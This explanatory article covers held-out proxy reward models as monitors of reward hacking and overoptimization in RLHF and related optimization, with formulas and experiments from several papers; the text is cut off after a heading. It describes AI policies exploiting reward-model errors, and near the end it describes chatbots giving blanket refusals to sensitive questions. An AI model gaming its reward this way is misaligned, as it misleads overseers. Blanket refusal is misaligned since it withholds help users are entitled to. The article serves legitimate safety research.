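# Held-out proxy models as monitors of exploitation during optimization

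## What is a held-out proxy model, and why watch one during optimization?

A held-out proxy model is a learned scoring model that is used to check an optimization but takes no part in it. Developers often want to optimize a system for something that is expensive to measure, such as whether people approve of a chatbot's answers. So they train a model to predict that quantity and optimize the system to raise the predicted score. The score can then rise because the system is getting better or because it is drifting toward outputs that the model wrongly rates highly. A second model, trained separately and never used as a reward, may not make the same mistakes. If its scores level off or fall while the first model's scores keep climbing, it becomes more likely that the system is exploiting the first model's mistakes.

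Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give answers people approve of. Human approval is the *true objective*. The company cannot ask people to rate every answer the chatbot produces in training. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used about half a million prompts for that stage in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The company therefore trains a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The reward model is a *proxy*, a learned model whose output stands in for the true objective. The chatbot is the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. For a language model, each action is the next token (a word or part of a word), chosen based on the text so far (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*).

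Other fields use other proxies. A *dynamics model* predicts the next state of an environment, such as the positions of a robot's joints, from the current state and the robot's action. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) fit neural networks to recorded movements by minimizing the squared error of the predicted next state, then train a policy on movements the networks generate. The true objective is the total reward the policy earns in the real environment, and the proxy's score is the total reward it earns in the model. In molecular design, a model that predicts a molecule's activity stands in for the laboratory measurement.

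In all these settings, *exploitation* means raising a proxy's score by taking advantage of the proxy's errors rather than by improving the true objective. Many papers call this reward hacking. *Overoptimization* means optimizing a proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving.

### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, so the company collects comparisons. To turn them into scores it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

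$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. The difference between two scores is then the log odds that a labeler prefers one answer to the other (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance for the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

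The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the fit unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. Raw scores of 3.1 from one reward model and 2.4 from another therefore can't be compared until someone puts them on a common scale. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

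### What optimization does to the chatbot

The company now freezes the reward model and optimizes the chatbot against it. The simplest method is *best-of-n*, which leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. The chatbot writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot repeatedly writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

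Either way, the answers move away from what the original chatbot would have written. *KL divergence* measures how far:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ the optimized one. The KL divergence is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as $\pi$ puts more weight on answers that $\pi_0$ would rarely give. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, researchers use the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ instead of estimating the divergence. The formula is strictly an upper bound, and it gives about 6 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the chatbot near its starting point.

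KL divergence works well for comparing policies optimized with the same method, but poorly for comparing policies optimized with different methods. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared best-of-n and PPO policies that had reached the same average reward. Human labelers judged their summaries about equally good, even though the PPO policy had a higher KL divergence from the starting policy.

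### The gold reward model design

By 2022 researchers had seen optimization against reward models go wrong, but measuring the effect properly would have required an enormous number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model and whose scores they treated as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized a chatbot against each smaller model and tracked its gold score during optimization. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the chatbot's average score before optimization was zero.

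At first both scores rose. As KL divergence grew, the small model's score went on rising while the gold score flattened, peaked and fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score for best-of-n followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small model and its data. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization.

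One of the prompts was a riddle about something full of holes that still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter reward model selecting the answer, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the small model and 0.48 on the gold model. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the small model and −0.34 on the gold model. At $n = 30{,}000$, the selected answer was about potholes, and the gold score rose back to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are so noisy that the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

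Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the pattern with openly available models, and also ran a version in which they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. In the newest follow-up, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed. Their measured peaks fit the predicted dependence on $M$ closely, though for the smallest reward models a plain $\log M$ fit about as well. Past $K \approx \log M$, further optimization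 brings no gain and risks overoptimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles $\log M$, so postponing the problem takes much more data, which is a reason to want a warning while the optimization runs.

The gold design cannot supply that warning. Gao and colleagues could measure the truth directly because they had defined it as one model's output. A company with a real chatbot has only human comparisons and the models it can train on them. It can plot a held-out proxy's score in place of the gold model's, but that score doesn't define the truth.

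### The monitoring procedure

In outline, the company does the following.

1. Split the data or vary the training. It can divide the human comparisons into separate portions, or change the random seed, the architecture or the pretrained model underneath.
2. Fit several proxies. It checks each on comparisons that the proxy has not seen, then puts all the scores on a common scale, for instance by subtracting each proxy's average score for the starting chatbot's answers.
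3. Optimize against one of them, the *training proxy*. The others are *held-out proxies* and supply no reward and no gradient.
4. Save a copy of the chatbot (a checkpoint) at regular intervals, have each copy answer the same large set of prompts, and score the answers with every proxy.
5. Compare. The *score gap* is the training proxy's score minus the held-out proxy's score on the same answers. The company plots both scores, and the gap, against training steps or KL divergence.
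6. Act on what the curves show: read the suspicious answers, collect fresh human ratings, or stop and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ran a current version of this with verifiers, models that grade an answer against a written list of criteria. Both verifiers were general language models given grading instructions, so neither had to be fitted to comparisons. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers as GPT-4o-mini on a set of hard medical prompts from outside the training data. Claude cost at least twenty times as much per token, too much to use on every training answer. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the held-out score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the training verifier's score climbed to 72%.

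Yang and colleagues call Claude the gold judge, but it does not define the truth as Gao's gold model did. They draw no conclusion from the size of the gap between its scores and the training verifier's, because a stricter grader gives lower marks from the first step onward, even without exploitation. They look at the trend instead, because a constant bias in either grader cannot make one curve turn down while the other rises. A bias that changes as the answers change could do so, and they say their comparison alone cannot rule that out. They also examined which criteria the training verifier had wrongly credited.

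### A validation set, with differences

Monitoring a held-out proxy is like using a validation set, a standard precaution in machine learning. A developer sets aside part of the labeled data, tracks the model's error on it during training, and stops when that error starts to rise, because from then on the model is fitting quirks of its training examples. Bai and colleagues made this comparison explicitly when they trained one set of reward models to optimize against and another to evaluate with. The chatbot corresponds to the model in training, the training proxy to the training data, and the held-out proxy to the validation set.

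The last of these correspondences is weak because a held-out proxy supplies predictions, whereas a validation set holds true labels, or at least labels that people supplied for those examples. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a held-out panel of three leading language models from different companies and checked its members against human graders. They scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class of verdict equal weight. That is about as well as human graders agree with one another, but it still leaves many wrong verdicts. Some will be *model-specific errors*, which one proxy makes and the others do not, and these show up in the gap. A *shared error*, which the training proxy and all the held-out proxies make in the same direction, does not show up there because it raises every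 curve at once.

A validation set also comes from the same fixed distribution as the training data. A held-out proxy has to score answers from a chatbot that is moving away from that data as it is optimized against an imperfect proxy. Kurutach and colleagues make this point about dynamics models. Cross-validation can show that a model predicts well on states like those in its data, but policy optimization steers toward states where data are scarce and the model is inaccurate. They also tried stopping early based on fresh starting states, but found this insufficient because the same learned model still evaluated the policy and tended to repeat its mistakes.

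Reward models show the same weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 of them for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. On ordinary held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 had nearly identical accuracy, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. They disagreed more once optimization began. When one model picked the best of $n$ answers, the others scored its picks lower than it did, and during reinforcement learning they increasingly disagreed on how to rank the chatbot's answers. High accuracy before the run is therefore weak evidence that a held-out proxy will be accurate at step 500.

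A holdout set becomes less reliable with repeated use, even when its labels are true. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets an analyst query a holdout set repeatedly while adjusting later queries to earlier answers. Its guarantees hold only within a fixed budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. A company that repeatedly picks checkpoints by their held-out scores is also adapting to the held-out check.

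### Three things to do with several reward models

A company that has trained five reward models does not have to keep four of them out. It could build an *ensemble* (several models trained for the same task) into the reward itself. Coste and colleagues set out the options. The plainest is to average:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i$$

Suppose the five models score an answer 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the 4 is a mistake. Averaging the scores to 1.6 reduces the error, but the answer still scores higher than it should, so training still rewards the chatbot for giving it.

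Another option is to penalize disagreement, by subtracting a multiple of the variance among the scores:

$$R_{\text{penalized}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The variance in the example is 1.44, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the reward drops to 0.88. A simpler version uses the lowest of the five scores as the reward, which gives 1. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues disagree about how far such rewards prevent overoptimization, but with either reward, all five models affect what the chatbot learns.

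Monitoring keeps the held-out models separate from the model used for training. The chatbot trains on the first model alone and receives its full score of 4, while the other four models score the same answer at 1. The company can see the gap of 3, but monitoring does not by itself prevent the exploitation. The held-out scores are informative because the optimizer has not been rewarded for raising them. Once a model's score enters the reward, the optimizer can exploit that model's errors too, and agreement among the models becomes less informative. Kurutach and colleagues trained a policy on an ensemble's predictions and decided when to stop by counting how many of the same models showed improvement, so none of those models was held out.

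## What can the gap between two proxies reveal, and what can it not?

What a held-out proxy can reveal depends on which errors it shares with the training proxy. A small statistical model makes this exact. Write the training proxy's score for an answer as $R_1$ and the held-out proxy's score as $R_2$, and split each into parts:

$$R_1 = V + S + e_1 \qquad\qquad R_2 = V + S + e_2$$

Here $V$ is the true value of the answer, $S$ is the shared error, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the model-specific errors. If both proxies overrate confident-sounding answers, that error is part of $S$, but if only the training proxy overrates bulleted lists, that error is part of $e_1$. Across answers, all four quantities are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The model-specific errors have the same variance, $\mathrm{var}(e)$.

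*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits errors into shared and individual parts for panels of any size. Gao and colleagues used a simpler version, with one proxy and one noise term, to interpret their overoptimization curves.

### What selecting on one proxy does to the other

Suppose best-of-$n$ selects answers by $R_1$. A high $R_1$ can come from a high $V$, a high $S$ or a high $e_1$, and the selection cannot tell these apart. With normal distributions, each part contributes in proportion to its variance. If an answer scores $r$ above average on the training proxy, its expected true value is

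$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid R_1 = r] = \frac{\mathrm{var}(V)}{\mathrm{var}(V)+\mathrm{var}(S)+\mathrm{var}(e)}\; r$$

The expected values of $S$ and $e_1$ follow the same formula, with their own variances on top. The held-out proxy's own error $e_2$ had no influence on the selection, so it still averages zero. Adding up the parts, selection raises $V$, $R_2$ and $R_1$ in the ratio

$$\mathrm{var}(V) \;:\; \mathrm{var}(V)+\mathrm{var}(S) \;:\; \mathrm{var}(V)+\mathrm{var}(S)+\mathrm{var}(e)$$

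The score gap is $R_1 - R_2 = e_1 - e_2$. Both $V$ and $S$ cancel, so the average gap after selection equals the average of $e_1$ and includes none of the shared error.

For example, if $\mathrm{var}(V) = 1$ and $\mathrm{var}(S) = \mathrm{var}(e) = 0.5$, then $R_1$ has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-100 raises $R_1$ by about 3.55. The held-out score $R_2$ rises by three quarters of that (2.66), and the true value rises by half (1.77).

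The gap is therefore 0.89, and a developer can correctly conclude from it that the training proxy exaggerates the improvement. The held-out score $R_2$, at 2.66, still exceeds the true improvement by another 0.89 because selection also favored the shared error. Treating 2.66 as the corrected figure would therefore be a mistake. The gap equals this remaining overstatement here because $S$ and $e$ have equal variances.

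*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of overstatement to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. A held-out proxy is like a second appraiser who did not bid. The appraiser's estimate corrects for the winner's own mistake, but not for a mistake they both made, such as misreading the same catalog.

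The same pattern holds for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives how much the best possible policy gains on any score, including scores it was not trained on. The gain equals the covariance between that score and $e^{R_1/\lambda}$ over the starting policy's answers, divided by the average of $e^{R_1/\lambda}$. With normal distributions, this reduces to the score's covariance with $R_1$, divided by $\lambda$. In the example, $V$, $R_2$ and $R_1$ gain $1/\lambda$, $1.5/\lambda$ and $2/\lambda$, the same ratio as under best-of-$n$.

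### Why the scores alone cannot expose the shared error

The developer in the example sees $R_1$ rise by 3.55 and $R_2$ by 2.66. Many situations would produce exactly those curves. The table lists four, all with best-of-100 and $\mathrm{var}(e) = 0.5$.

| var(V) | var(S) | Rise in R₁ | Rise in R₂ | Score gap | Rise in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 0.89 | 2.66 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 0.89 | 1.77 |
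| 0.5 | 1 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 0.89 | 0 |

The developer's plots look the same whether the held-out score measures a real improvement correctly or its whole gain is shared error and the answers have not improved. More elaborate statistics on the scores would not distinguish these cases, because $V$ and $S$ enter both scores only through their sum.

Afrin and Shihab prove, without assuming normal distributions, that judges' scores alone cannot separate the judges' shared error from the true value. Adding any function of the answer that averages zero to the true value, and subtracting it from every judge's error, leaves every score unchanged. Separating the two therefore requires an outside measurement, which they call an anchor, or an extra assumption about how the errors behave.

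More held-out proxies do not change this as long as they share $S$. Each would rise by 2.66 on average, and the developer might mistake their agreement for confirmation. If the errors of any two proxies have correlation $\rho$, then averaging $J$ of them reduces the error variance only as much as averaging

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones would. In the example $\rho$ is 0.5. Five proxies are worth 1.67 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. The disagreement among the proxies is no guide to the remaining error, because it depends only on $\mathrm{var}(e)$. A panel can agree closely and be badly wrong together, or disagree a lot and have a reliable average.

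Fresh human ratings are the obvious reference point for detecting error that the two proxies share. If a rating equals $V$ plus noise unrelated to the proxies' errors, the noise averages out over many answers. The average rating of the selected answers would then rise by 1.77, and comparing this with the held-out score's rise of 2.66 would reveal the shared error.

Estimating the *variance* of the shared error from the same ratings is harder. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the anchor looks like an error that all the judges share. If the ratings' noise and the shared error each have a variance of 0.5, subtracting the ratings from the proxies' scores would give an estimated shared-error variance of 1, twice the real figure, while the disagreement among the proxies would stay the same. They propose using two anchors with independent errors and computing the covariance between the two resulting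 sets of error estimates, which cancels the anchors' noise. They find this most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge. Two closely related language models would be a poor choice because their errors are likely to be correlated.

### A gap grows even while optimization helps

In the example, the gap grows from 0.54 at best-of-10 to 0.89 at best-of-100 and 1.15 at best-of-1,000, while the true value rises from 1.09 to 1.77 to 2.29. Both roughly double because each is a fixed fraction of the rise in $R_1$. A developer who stopped at $n = 10$ because a gap had appeared would miss more than half of the improvement available at $n = 1{,}000$.

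So the developer should expect a gap with any imperfect proxy, even when optimization is going well, and can predict its size before optimizing. The held-out score rises by 0.75 for each unit of the training score, where 0.75 is the correlation between the two proxies on the starting chatbot's answers. (If the proxies had different variances, the regression slope would replace the correlation.) The developer learns little from a gap that matches this prediction. This model cannot produce a held-out score that drops below the predicted line, so such a drop is evidence of a worse kind of error, especially if the held-out score starts falling while $R_1$ is still rising.

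Even the size of the gap between a training proxy and the gold model can be a poor guide to which optimization method will end up better. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ at equal scores on the training proxy. Reinforcement learning at first had the larger gap, but it went on to reach a higher peak gold score.

### What makes the true value fall

In the model so far, $V$ never stops rising, because selection always favors it, even if it also favors errors. Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this kind cannot explain the falling gold scores they observed. We have to drop one of the model's assumptions to get overoptimization.

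One candidate is the normal distribution of the errors. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which makes them much more common than under a normal distribution. As a crude example, suppose a proxy scores answers perfectly except that one answer in 1,000, regardless of its quality, gets 10 extra points, while $V$ has a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-100 usually contains no such answer, and the selected answer's true value averages about 2.3. Best-of-3,000 contains about three, and one of them nearly always wins. The winner's true value then averages only about 0.9, because the choice is effectively among only a few faulty answers.

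If every error were the same size, $V$ would recover at still larger $n$, because the proxy would pick the best of many faulty answers. Heavy-tailed errors prevent this recovery because increasing $n$ keeps turning up larger errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of $V$ and has a sufficiently heavier tail than $V$, the average true value of answers scoring above a threshold returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. They also show that a heavy-tailed reward allows policies with arbitrarily high proxy scores and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, so a KL penalty does not protect against this failure. If the independent error has light enough tails, as a normally distributed error does, and $V$ has no upper limit, harder selection raises the true value without limit.

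Independent errors can prevent optimization from improving the chatbot, but they cannot push $V$ below its starting average, however heavy their tails. This is because a better answer always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold as a worse one.

Heavy tails may not explain the failures of real reward models. Kwa and colleagues had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked approximately normal. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were more ambiguous, but still consistent with light tails. Kwa and colleagues therefore attribute the fall that Gao and colleagues saw to the failure of a different assumption, that error and true value are independent.

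Kwa and colleagues give a small example in which that assumption fails. $V$ is normal with variance 1, and the proxy has an error of variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tails are light. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers, because only those can have a large positive error. The paper gives the limit of $V$ under ever harder selection as 0. Working through the example gives 1 instead, because a normal error favors the top of the range. Under either limit, $V$ stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the error were independent.

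Gao and colleagues' explanation is that errors get worse as the answers move away from the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization then makes answers longer even when the extra length no longer improves them.

Suppose the true value of an answer of length $L$ is $V = L - L^2/4$, and the training data contain only short answers, for which $V$ is close to $L$. A proxy fitted to them learns roughly $R = L$. As optimization lengthens the answers, $V$ rises to 1 at $L = 2$, falls to zero at $L = 4$, and is negative after that, while $R$ keeps rising. $V$ has the same shape as the best-of-$n$ curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ that Gao and colleagues fitted to their gold scores. They interpret the $\beta$ term, which bends the curve downward, as mostly the effect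 of errors outside the training data.

Whether a held-out proxy would detect any of this depends on whether it shares the new error. If the training proxy alone gives 10 extra points to odd answers, the error is part of $e_1$, and $R_2$ falls along with $V$. Monitoring works best in this case. But a second proxy fitted to the same short answers would probably learn $R = L$ as well. Both scores would then rise together, with no gap, while the chatbot got worse. So a falling held-out score is good evidence that the chatbot is getting worse, but a rising score is much weaker evidence that it isn't.

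### Two biases in molecular design

The model above assumes that each proxy's error splits into two parts. *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies* (Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami, 2023) derives a similar split from how proxies are trained. It studies a common practice in molecular design, in which researchers fit a predictor $\hat f$ to $N$ molecules with measured properties, train a generator $\hat G$ to produce molecules that $\hat f$ scores highly, and report $\hat f$'s average score for the generated molecules as the generator's performance.

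To see how far off that figure is, imagine a predictor $f_\infty$ with the same architecture and training method as $\hat f$, but fitted to unlimited data from the same source. Write $J(G, f)$ for the average score that predictor $f$ gives to the molecules from generator $G$, and $J^\star(G)$ for their true average property. Then the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\hat G,\hat f)-J^\star(\hat G)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[J(\hat G,\hat f)-J(\hat G,f_\infty)\big]}_{\text{reuse and finiteness}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[J(\hat G,f_\infty)-J^\star(\hat G)\big]}_{\text{misspecification}}$$

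The *reuse-and-finiteness bias* arises because the same limited sample trained both the predictor and the generator. For large samples, it shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The *misspecification bias* remains even with unlimited data. If the predictor's architecture cannot represent the true property exactly, even $f_\infty$ only fits the source molecules as well as the architecture allows, and it can make large errors on the unfamiliar molecules that the generator finds.

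Two predictors with the same architecture, trained on separate samples from the same source, have the same $f_\infty$. They therefore share the misspecification bias, and the gap between them cannot reveal it. One way to build a held-out proxy is to split the sample, train the generator and one predictor on the first portion, and train a second predictor on the other. Kajino and colleagues advise against using the difference between the two predictors' average scores to estimate even the reuse-and-finiteness bias, because the error of that estimate is of order $1/N$, the same order as the bias itself.

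In ordinary supervised learning, the second portion of data is a test set used to estimate average error, and that estimate is correct on average even when the test set is small. Here the second portion trains another predictor. Because training is not a linear operation, averaging many predictors, each fitted to a small sample, generally does not produce the predictor that unlimited data would.

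In their formulas, the reuse-and-finiteness bias is approximately $(A+B)/N$ for large $N$. The term $A$ comes from the generator adapting to quirks of the sample that also trained its predictor. The term $B$ comes from the predictor's average departure from $f_\infty$ when data are limited, and it would exist even if the generator had never seen the sample. With the data split in half, their expansion gives an expected difference of $2A/N$. The adaptation term doubles because each predictor has only half the data, while $B$ cancels because two predictors trained on equally many molecules have the same average departure. So part of the error from limited data is also shared error. Giving the held-out predictor much more data than the training predictor would make $B$ appear in the difference, but researchers with that much data would usually want to train on it.

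Kajino and colleagues propose a bootstrap instead. They draw $N$ molecules with replacement from the original $N$ and train a new predictor and a new generator on this resample. Then they score the new generator's molecules with both the new predictor and the original one, and take the difference. The original sample stands in for the unlimited data, so the original predictor stands in for $f_\infty$. Averaging the difference over many resamples estimates the whole reuse-and-finiteness bias, including $B$, with an error of order $1/N^2$. The researchers then subtract this estimate from the reported performance.

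The experiment treated one predictor's output as the true value, as Gao and colleagues had done. This predictor estimated how strongly a molecule inhibits CCR5, a receptor on immune cells, on a logarithmic scale where one unit means a tenfold difference in the concentration required. The generator was a reinforcement learning agent that chose from 64 reaction templates and about 150,000 reactants. The training sample ranged from 64 to 8,192 molecules, with five repeats of each setting, and a predictor trained on 100,000 molecules approximated $f_\infty$.

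At 128 molecules, the misspecification bias was about twice the reuse-and-finiteness bias. With larger samples, the reuse-and-finiteness bias shrank, as the theory predicts. Below 128 molecules the theory failed, presumably because it holds only for large enough samples. The generators' true performance barely depended on the sample size. It reached about 6.8, compared with 5.8 for random choices, so the optimization helped considerably, although the predictor overstated the gain.

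The generators trained on different samples were also similar to one another. Kajino and colleagues conclude that the bias came mainly from the predictor's limited data, and little from the generator exploiting one particular sample. In the formula, this means $B$ outweighed $A$. If so, an even split would have missed most of the bias it was supposed to measure, as well as all of the misspecification bias.

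With 1,000 molecules and 20 resamples, the bootstrap underestimated the reuse-and-finiteness bias, but subtracting its estimate still brought the reported performance closer to the truth. It did not reduce the misspecification bias. Training the generator to stay close to the molecules in the data did, but it made the generator's molecules worse. The bootstrap also takes a lot of compute, since every resample needs its own optimization run. Twenty extra runs are feasible for a small molecular generator, but a company is unlikely to train its chatbot twenty more times to correct one performance estimate.

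### What a larger ensemble converges to

Averaging many proxies into the reward would leave less for a monitor to find. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove how far this can go. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be reward models drawn independently from the same distribution, for instance by repeating the training with new random seeds. Let $R_n$ be their average and $\bar r$ the average over all the models that the procedure could have produced. Let $\pi(r, \lambda)$ be the best policy for reward $r$ under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$. Then, for bounded rewards,

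$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi(R_n,\lambda)}[V] \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi(\bar r,\lambda)}[V] \qquad \text{at a rate of } O(1/\sqrt{n})$$

Four times as many models halve the bound on the remaining difference. But the limit is the policy that is best for $\bar r$, the ensemble's mean reward. If the reward models are right on average, that is also the best policy for the true value. If they share a bias, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to the one that is best for the biased reward. (The written proof covers the unbiased case, but the same steps work with $\bar r$ in place of the true reward.)

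The rate can also be less useful than it looks because it omits a constant. In the worst case, this constant is $e^{2B/\lambda}/\lambda$, where $B$ now stands for the largest absolute reward. With $B = 1$, the constant is about 7 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 5 billion at $\lambda = 0.1$. This is only an upper bound, and convergence is much faster in the Gaussian example. Still, the theorem's guarantee is weakest under strong optimization, which is where overoptimization happens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

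In the Gaussian example, $\bar r$ is $V + S$. Best-of-100 selection raises the true value by 1.77 with a single proxy, 1.98 with the average of five proxies, and 2.05 with the average of unlimited proxies. A perfect proxy would give 2.51. Averaging helps, but once it removes the model-specific errors, all of the selection acts on $V$ and $S$, and the contribution of the shared error grows from 0.89 to 1.02. The unlimited ensemble's score rises by 3.07, and so does the score of any new held-out proxy from the same source. The gap between them is zero on average, even though both overstate the true improvement by about 50%.

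## What happened when language models were trained against one reward model and scored by another?

Experiments are needed to measure how much error two real reward models share. In an early one, *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained language models to answer questions by searching the web. Human ratings were noisy and expensive, so they compared versions of the system with a "validation" reward model, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on a separate split of the data. This model predicted human preferences well when best-of-$n$ had picked the answers. Nakano and colleagues vouched for it only when nobody had used reinforcement learning against a reward model, though a developer most needs a monitor during that kind of training.

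### One set of comparisons, split in half

The following year, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used held-out reward models to monitor reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, split their human comparisons in half and trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on each half. They used one set as training proxies and the other as held-out proxies.

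They then trained chatbots of the same seven sizes in two series of runs. In one series, they trained every chatbot against the 52-billion-parameter training proxy, and in the other, they trained each chatbot against a training proxy of its own size. All seven held-out proxies scored every chatbot throughout training, giving 49 pairings of chatbot and held-out proxy per series.

To make the scores comparable, Bai and colleagues had every reward model score the same few thousand held-out samples, then subtracted each model's average from its scores. This aligns the zero points but not the spread, so if one model gives more extreme scores than another, the gap between them can grow without any exploitation. The problem is smallest for two models of the same size, trained in the same way on equal amounts of data.

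In every run, the training and held-out scores agreed closely at first, but later the held-out proxy gave lower scores than the training proxy. In the example Bai and colleagues describe, this happened after about 150,000 training samples. They conclude that the chatbot had over-optimized the training proxy, which had become overconfident about the chatbot's answers.

Normally distributed errors would have opened a gap between the two reward models' scores from the beginning, so the gap's late start fits better with errors that grow as the chatbot moves away from the training data. However, the held-out score could have been lower than the training score and still rising, so the chatbot may have kept improving.

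Bai and colleagues also conclude that larger reward models are more robust. Chatbots trained against small proxies eventually scored badly under the 52-billion-parameter model, and larger held-out proxies separated the bigger chatbots from the smaller ones more clearly. Neither result is decisive, because a 52-billion-parameter model may give higher scores to chatbots trained against another model of the same size and pretraining, and a proxy that separates chatbots clearly may still be easy to exploit. Gao and colleagues later provided better evidence with their gold-model experiments, in which larger reward models withstood more optimization.

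The reward models in both halves went through the same three stages of training: ordinary language-model pretraining, a second round of pretraining on comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally training on human comparisons. Only the last stage differed between the halves, and even those comparisons came from one collection effort, with answers written almost entirely by 52-billion-parameter models. Bai and colleagues warn that the experiments "are not conclusive" because the two sets of models may fail in correlated ways. Later work found that shared pretraining does make such tests too lenient.

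These runs also limited the chatbot's answers to 32 tokens, compared with 128 in the rest of the paper. This left the chatbot little room to raise its score by writing longer answers, a familiar kind of exploitation.

A held-out proxy can miss a flaw that both halves of the data share. At an earlier stage of the same project, many of the chatbots gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending professional help to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected the harmlessness data. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful of two, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. A flat refusal was enough for a very high score. Both halves of that data would have lacked such examples, so a held-out proxy trained on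 one half would probably have rewarded the refusals too.

### What crowdworkers thought of the progress

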